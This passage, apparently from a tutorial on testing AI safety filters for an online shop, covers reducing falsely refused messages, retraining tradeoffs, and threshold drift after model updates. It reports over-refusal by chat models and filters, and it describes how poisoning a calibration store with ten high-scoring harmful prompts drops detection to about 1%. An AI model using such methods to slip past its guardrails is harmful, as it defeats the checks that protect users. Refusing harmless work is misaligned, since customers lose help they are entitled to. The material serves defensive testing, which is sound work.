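Each message in the first three rows comes from a different seed or customer, so the shop can treat the tests as independent. The experts should be people who didn't build the filter, and they should see its verdict after every attempt, since an adaptive attacker could often work out the verdict.

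The two failed conditions call for different responses. For the discovery estimate, running another 2,000 inputs may be enough, although the shop will then have to deal with any new groups they reveal. More testing is unlikely to help with the Polish result, because 4 misses in 99 messages suggest a true miss rate of around 4%, and proving that the rate is below 5% would take a great many more messages. Averaging the languages would have hidden this problem, because the filter missed only 4 of all 792 messages, which gives an upper limit of 1.2%.

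## Fixing failures and repeating the tests after every change

Someone has to change the shop's filter so that it catches the Polish messages it now misses. A change can break something that used to work, or fix only the misses the testers happened to find.

### Cutting a failure down to its smallest form

Most of the words in a failing message have nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging removes them automatically. Its standard algorithm, ddmin, cuts the message into pieces, tests each piece alone, then tests the message with one piece removed at a time. If a shorter version still fails, it repeats the process on that version, and if none does, it tries smaller pieces. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the failure disappear.

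*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to harmless requests that chat models refuse. In a question about how to kill a computer process, the smallest part that still caused a refusal was the word "kill". The shop can do the same with a customer's question about how it protects other people's data. The table uses illustrative verdicts and leaves out a few tries that passed.

| Text sent to the filter | Verdict |
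|---|---|
| "Hi there, can you tell me how your shop keeps the data of other customers safe?" | Block |
| "Hi there, can you tell me how your" | Pass |
| "shop keeps the data of other customers safe?" | Block |
| "shop keeps the data" | Pass |
| "of other customers safe?" | Block |
| "other customers" | Block |
| "other" or "customers" alone | Pass |

The reduction takes about a dozen queries and supports the shop's guess that the classifier reacts to the phrase "other customers". To create new tests, Zhou and colleagues had a language model write harmless prompts around such fragments, then had several models check that the prompts were harmless. The shop could similarly test "Do other customers like this coat?"

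Deleting words doesn't work for misses, because it can reduce a forbidden message to a harmless one like "Hi", which the filter is right to pass. For misses, the shop can keep undoing changes, as it did after the fuzzing campaign. If its tool also deletes words, the shop needs a way to check that each shorter message is still forbidden.

Reduction can also hide a cause. Suppose a request gets through both because it is in Polish and because it follows a long complaint. The tool may remove the complaint, and nobody will notice the second problem. *SEDCoT* (2026), which describes a system for translating old COBOL programs, warns that early reduction can lead to overly specific repairs for this reason. The system uses the full input until the last round, and only then the reduced one. The shop should likewise keep the original message with the short one.

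Deleting words from an uploaded table could break its format and cause a different failure. Some reducers avoid this by removing whole branches of the file's structure. *AutoDiDact* (2026) works out that structure from the failing input, so nobody has to supply a grammar.

### Finding the faulty component

The shop next sends each reduced failure through the filter again and logs what every stage receives and returns. The fix belongs in the first stage that goes wrong. The logs for the groups from the fuzzing campaign might show the following (all results are illustrative).

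| Group | What the log shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 25 misses with old order numbers | No pattern rule finds the number | Add the old format to the rule |
| 150 misses after a long complaint | The request never reaches the classifier | Read long messages in overlapping segments |
| 140 misses in Polish | The whole request arrives but scores low | Retrain with forbidden and permitted Polish messages |
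| 290 misses about a relative's parcel | The whole request arrives but scores low | Retrain with indirect requests |
| 310 false blocks about gifts | The classifier gets the same words whoever placed the order | Let the filter look up who placed the order |
| 170 false blocks about other customers' data | The phrase "other customers" raises the score | Retrain with harmless messages that contain it |

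Retraining would do nothing for the requests that never reach the classifier, and little for the gift questions.

If the filter and the model interpret an input differently, the team can either reject such inputs or send the model the normalised copy, as the normalising proxy did for web requests. Moving the threshold affects every group at once, so it makes sense only if many failures score just on the wrong side of it.

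### What a repair costs in false blocks

Rejecting unusual files blocks every customer whose unusual file was harmless. Reading more text can also block more harmless messages. As an illustration, if the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, a harmless message with five segments has a 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, chance of being blocked. The shop may need a higher threshold for long messages.

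When a language model acts as the filter, the usual repair is to add detail to its instructions. Kumar and colleagues tested four models with short instructions and again with definitions and examples for each forbidden category. They report F1 scores rather than error rates. If a test set contains only one kind of prompt, precision is 1, so a filter that scores *F* judged a fraction *F*/(2 − *F*) of the prompts correctly. The table uses this formula to convert the scores for one set of attacks and one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, assuming that each set contains only one kind of prompt.

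| Model | Attacks caught, short instructions | Attacks caught, detailed | Harmless prompts blocked, short instructions | Harmless prompts blocked, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 83% | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64% | 76% | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 86% | 22.5% | 23.5% |
| Mistral Large | 64% | 87% | 9.3% | 21.1% |

Every model caught more attacks and blocked more harmless prompts, but the number of extra false blocks per extra attack caught varied widely. Mistral Large had the largest increase in attacks caught, and its false blocks more than doubled. When Kumar and colleagues also told it to reason step by step, it got worse on both measures, catching only about 73% of the attacks and blocking about 30% of the harmless prompts.

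Kumar and colleagues conclude that any gain in security reduces usability. Their data support this for changes to instructions, but they didn't retrain a filter and compare it with its earlier version. Retraining can sometimes preserve more usability. For example, MTTM's retrained abuse classifier lost only 0.3 points of accuracy on its original test set.

### PIDS-Bench and difficult harmless messages

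In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured the drawbacks of a rule set, a threshold change and retraining on the same injection filters. Their benchmark contains 40,479 different prompts. They trained three classifiers on part of it, also tested four existing filters, and added a simple set of keyword rules for comparison. The best classifier, based on the small language model DeBERTa, had these average results over five training runs.

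| Test set | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,918 prompts similar to the training data | F1 of 0.988, 1.2% of harmless prompts blocked |
| Difficult harmless, from public collections | 872 prompts about security, instructions or how models behave | 31.4% blocked |
| Difficult harmless, written for the benchmark | 600 prompts that resemble attacks | 48.1% blocked |
| Obfuscated attacks | 405 attacks with altered characters | 98.7% caught |
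| Other domains | 2,000 medical, legal, financial and programming prompts | F1 of 0.960 |
| Changed structure | 1,998 prompts inside a data format, padded with text or given an official-looking opening | 81.1% of harmless prompts blocked |

The last figure doesn't measure the effect of structure alone, because the harmless prompts in that set came from the difficult ones. The result for obfuscated attacks looks better than it should, because the training data contained the same kinds of alteration. The 31.4% figure isn't a false-block rate for ordinary traffic, because Shire and Kim chose the prompts because of their topics. Two people independently checked 200 of the difficult harmless prompts and disagreed about only one, so bad labels don't explain the result.

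A second classifier, DistilBERT, failed in opposite ways in different domains, and averaging over the domains hid this. It caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming terms. In the legal domain, it caught nearly all attacks but blocked about 25% of harmless prompts.

The keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the ordinary attacks but blocked 22.9% of the difficult harmless prompts. The shop's rule for old order numbers should block far fewer harmless prompts, because an order number is much more specific than a word like "instructions".

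Moving the threshold didn't help enough either. For each classifier, Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more and blocked at most 10% of the public difficult prompts. They found none, and the lowest average block rate they reached was 22.6%. In one training run of the DeBERTa classifier, 32% of all the difficult harmless prompts scored above 0.9 and 63% scored below 0.1, which left only about 5% in the range where a reasonable threshold would fall.

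They then retrained the classifier with 419 extra harmless prompts, similar in style to the ones written for the benchmark. False blocks fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the benchmark, but barely changed on the public prompts, from 31.4% to 31.0%. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts instead made no clear difference. The F1 score on other domains fell slightly, from 0.960 to 0.947.

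If Shire and Kim had tested only on their own prompts, they would have thought the problem was solved. They did not try training on prompts from public collections, which might still work. The shop should at least take its extra harmless examples from real customers' messages as well as from its staff, and test on messages from customers who contributed nothing to the training set.

Retraining a filter on harmful content it missed can make it block the whole topic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor tries to prevent this in a filter it sells. When the filter misses a new kind of harmful content, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. All the harmless examples are on the same topic as the harmful ones, so the filter can't tell the two apart by topic. When the content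 is familiar but the style is new, most of the harmless examples are ordinary requests in that style.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours before. Ming and colleagues report that in two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats with no human help except to confirm each threat. For the shop, the same approach would mean pairing every missed request about a sister's parcel with a permitted question about a gift.

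### Holding back whole kinds of change

A retrained filter will usually do well on the failures it learned from, so the shop needs to test it on failures kept out of training. Selecting variants at random for the test set isn't enough. If one misspelled version of a message is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier is tested on nearly the same message it was trained on. All variants of a seed should go in the same set, as in PIDS-Bench.

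Even new seeds can give misleading results if the changes applied to them are familiar, as they were in MTTM's retest. The shop should reserve at least one whole class of change, such as surrounding context, and one source of messages for retesting only.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much a held-back source can matter. Fomin trained classifiers on language model activations, using 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts, and measured their AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

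One classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 when tested on random prompts from the collections it was trained on. When Fomin held back each collection from training in turn and tested on that collection, the AUROC fell to 0.912. This means the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. One reason is that eleven of the collections contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could score well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the collection 96.6% of the time.

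In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a filter still caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training. However, all four families aimed to extract the assistant's hidden instructions, so they may have had a lot in common. The filter also reportedly blocked no harmless prompts, but this result is less informative because the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the training ones.

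Suppose the shop retrains its classifier on reworded messages and holds back, for testing, messages that begin with a long complaint. If the miss rate falls from 8% to 1% on reworded messages but only from 8% to 7% on the held-back class (illustrative figures), the classifier has learned to handle rewording and little else. Once the shop uses that result to choose another repair, the held-back class is no longer a fresh test, so the next round needs a different class.

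### When an update moves the scores

A repair can also stop working without any change to the filter. A filter that reads the main model's activations depends on that model, so updating the model may shift every score while the threshold stays the same. In November 2026, Shire and Kim, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for 16 updates of public models, testing two of them on two datasets, giving 18 cases in total. They set each threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts before the update, then left the classifier and threshold unchanged.

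False blocks at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The table shows the largest rise and the one large fall.

| Update | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, from the base model to the version that follows instructions | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.9170 to 0.9112 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, from v0.1 to v0.2 | About 1% to less than 0.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.9776 to 0.9733 |

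In the first case, the filter would block fifteen times as many harmless messages, and in the second it would miss most of the harmful ones. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 and 0.0043 in these two cases, and it moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

AUROC can't detect such a failure because its calculation never uses the threshold. It depends only on whether

*s*(harmful) > *s*(harmless)

for each pair of prompts. If an update adds the same amount *c* to every score, both sides rise equally and AUROC stays the same. But the filter blocks a harmless prompt when *s*(harmless) + *c* ≥ *T*, where *T* is the fixed threshold, so a positive *c* causes more blocks. If harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold blocks 1% of them, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations increases false blocks to about 15%. Real updates also change the spread of the scores.

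In the first nine cases, eight false-block rates at least doubled. Nearly all of the updates in these cases turned a base model, which simply continues text, into one that follows instructions, and a shop would rarely make that switch in a running assistant. In the other nine cases, which are closer to normal practice, two rates at least doubled and one fell by more than half. Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

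### Re-setting the threshold safely

Running the same set of harmless prompts through the filter after every update can show whether its false-block rate has changed. Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of an update and a layer of the model. By counting how many of the prompts the filter blocked after the update, they identified 94% of the combinations where the false-block rate had at least doubled or halved, with false alarms on about 11% of the others. A check based on AUROC identified only 2% of the combinations with these large changes.

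If the rate has changed, the shop sorts the new scores and picks the threshold that again blocks 1% of the stored prompts. In the first nine cases, this brought the false-block rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target without any new labels. Resetting the threshold can't undo a loss of ranking quality, though. In the worst case, the filter caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

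With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, roughly the ten highest scores determine the threshold. Someone who can write to the store can therefore add ten harmful prompts that score very high. The tool treats them as harmless and raises the threshold until the filter blocks only those ten and anything that scores as high. In all nine cases, the filter then caught 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. In four cases, adding five high-scoring prompts was enough to lower detection by at least ten percentage points.

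The shop can limit who can write to the file and keep a checksum to reveal any edits. A checksum won't reveal bad prompts that were there from the start, so someone should read the 20 or so highest-scoring prompts before each re-set, which takes only a few minutes. Using unlabelled live traffic instead would be risky. A related repair cut detection to between 20% and 32% when harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of the traffic.

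Testing with harmless prompts alone can't reveal every problem. In one experiment, an attacker who controlled the model update weakened detection of one category of harm, and neither the AUROC check nor an estimate of the false-block rate caught it. Testing with a small secret set of labelled harmful prompts from each category exposed the loss. Shire and Kim designed that check after they had seen the attack's results, and nobody has tried to evade it. The precaution still takes little effort, and the shop already has labelled forbidden messages for each category.

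The shop's own classifier reads text rather than activations, so replacing the assistant's model won't change the classifier's scores. Retraining the classifier will change them, and a supplier's update to a bought filter may change that filter's scores.

### Tests that stop working unnoticed

The tests can also become outdated as the program changes. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 342 OSS-Fuzz projects by following each project's harness, its set of fuzz targets. On average, coverage fell only slightly when nobody updated the harness. But about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months.

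Fuzzing of the data-transfer program curl was ineffective for about a year, from late 2022 to early 2024. The encryption library curl needed no longer built, which disabled some of curl's fuzz targets. The other targets kept running, so OSS-Fuzz reported no failure.

Görz and colleagues examined 322 cases, most of them sharp drops in coverage, and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
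| The set of stored test inputs was very small or had shrunk, often after an unreported error | 158 |
| The program had new or changed code | 71 |
| The report had started to count code from outside the project | 47 |
| Some fuzz targets no longer built | 27 |
| Other or unclear | 19 |

In many of these cases, the measurement had changed rather than the testing. The averages also leave out harnesses that broke completely, and 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of failed builds. Görz and colleagues have since added warnings to the OSS-Fuzz tools for missing fuzz targets and measurement errors. The tools now also report the number of stored inputs.

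The shop could repeat curl's lost year if somebody renamed a language code and a script then skipped every Polish message. The remaining tests would all pass. To catch this, the shop should record how many messages of each class the filter received and raise an alarm if a number drops. It should also keep a few mutants that its tests have already detected and include them in every run. If the tests later miss one, something is wrong with the tests.

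### A schedule

The shop can choose which tests to run based on what has changed, since running every test after each edit would be slow and waiting for a quarterly campaign would leave new faults in place for months. The times are illustrative and exclude human reading.

| When | What to run | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every change to the code or rules | The 1,100 labelled messages with three quick relations each, and all repaired failures | About 2 minutes |
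| Every update to a model, prompt, classifier or supplier's filter | Stored harmless messages at the current threshold, secret forbidden messages, the marker tests, and old and new versions on 10,000 customer messages | About 10 minutes |
| Every night | A short fuzzing run with fixed settings, and a small check of bought filters in case the supplier changed something | 10 minutes |
| Every month | Long fuzzing with new seeds, and mutants that need no retraining | A few hours |
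| Every quarter | Retrained mutants, a new held-back class of change, experts, and a review of the list of factors | Several days |

Retraining a classifier always changes some verdicts, so a single difference between the old and new versions shouldn't stop its release. But pattern rules don't vary by chance, so if the new version misses a message that a rule used to catch, that should stop the release.

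The stored harmless messages need replacing too. If they all date from last winter, a threshold based on them may block too many customers during the summer sale. The shop could replace a quarter of them every three months, after someone has read the new ones.

### Storing failures and reporting them

The most useful test messages are often real ones, which contain names, addresses and order numbers. The shop should replace these with fictional customers' details before saving a message. The replacement may change the filter's verdict, so the tool has to run the new version and check that the failure remains. If the failure disappears, the shop can keep the original for a limited time and let only a few people access it. Data protection law may restrict how long the shop can keep it.

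Anyone who reads a list of the messages a filter missed can use it to get past the filter. Ordinary test reports can therefore identify each message by a number and a checksum, with the text stored elsewhere. Shire and Kim published the data splits for their threshold study this way, without the prompts. The secret forbidden messages need the tightest control and must never enter the training data.

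If the fault is in a bought filter, the shop should first check that the supplier's policy covers the message. It can then send the supplier a private report with the reduced message, the filter's version and settings, the expected verdict and the number of similar failures. A report of 40 failures from 15 different seeds is harder to dismiss than one odd example. The two sides can agree on a repair date, and the shop can add its own temporary rule in the meantime.

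The shop should send the supplier only some of the failures in each group and keep the rest. A supplier under time pressure may train the filter on exactly the messages it received, and the shop can check for this by testing the repaired filter on the ones it kept.
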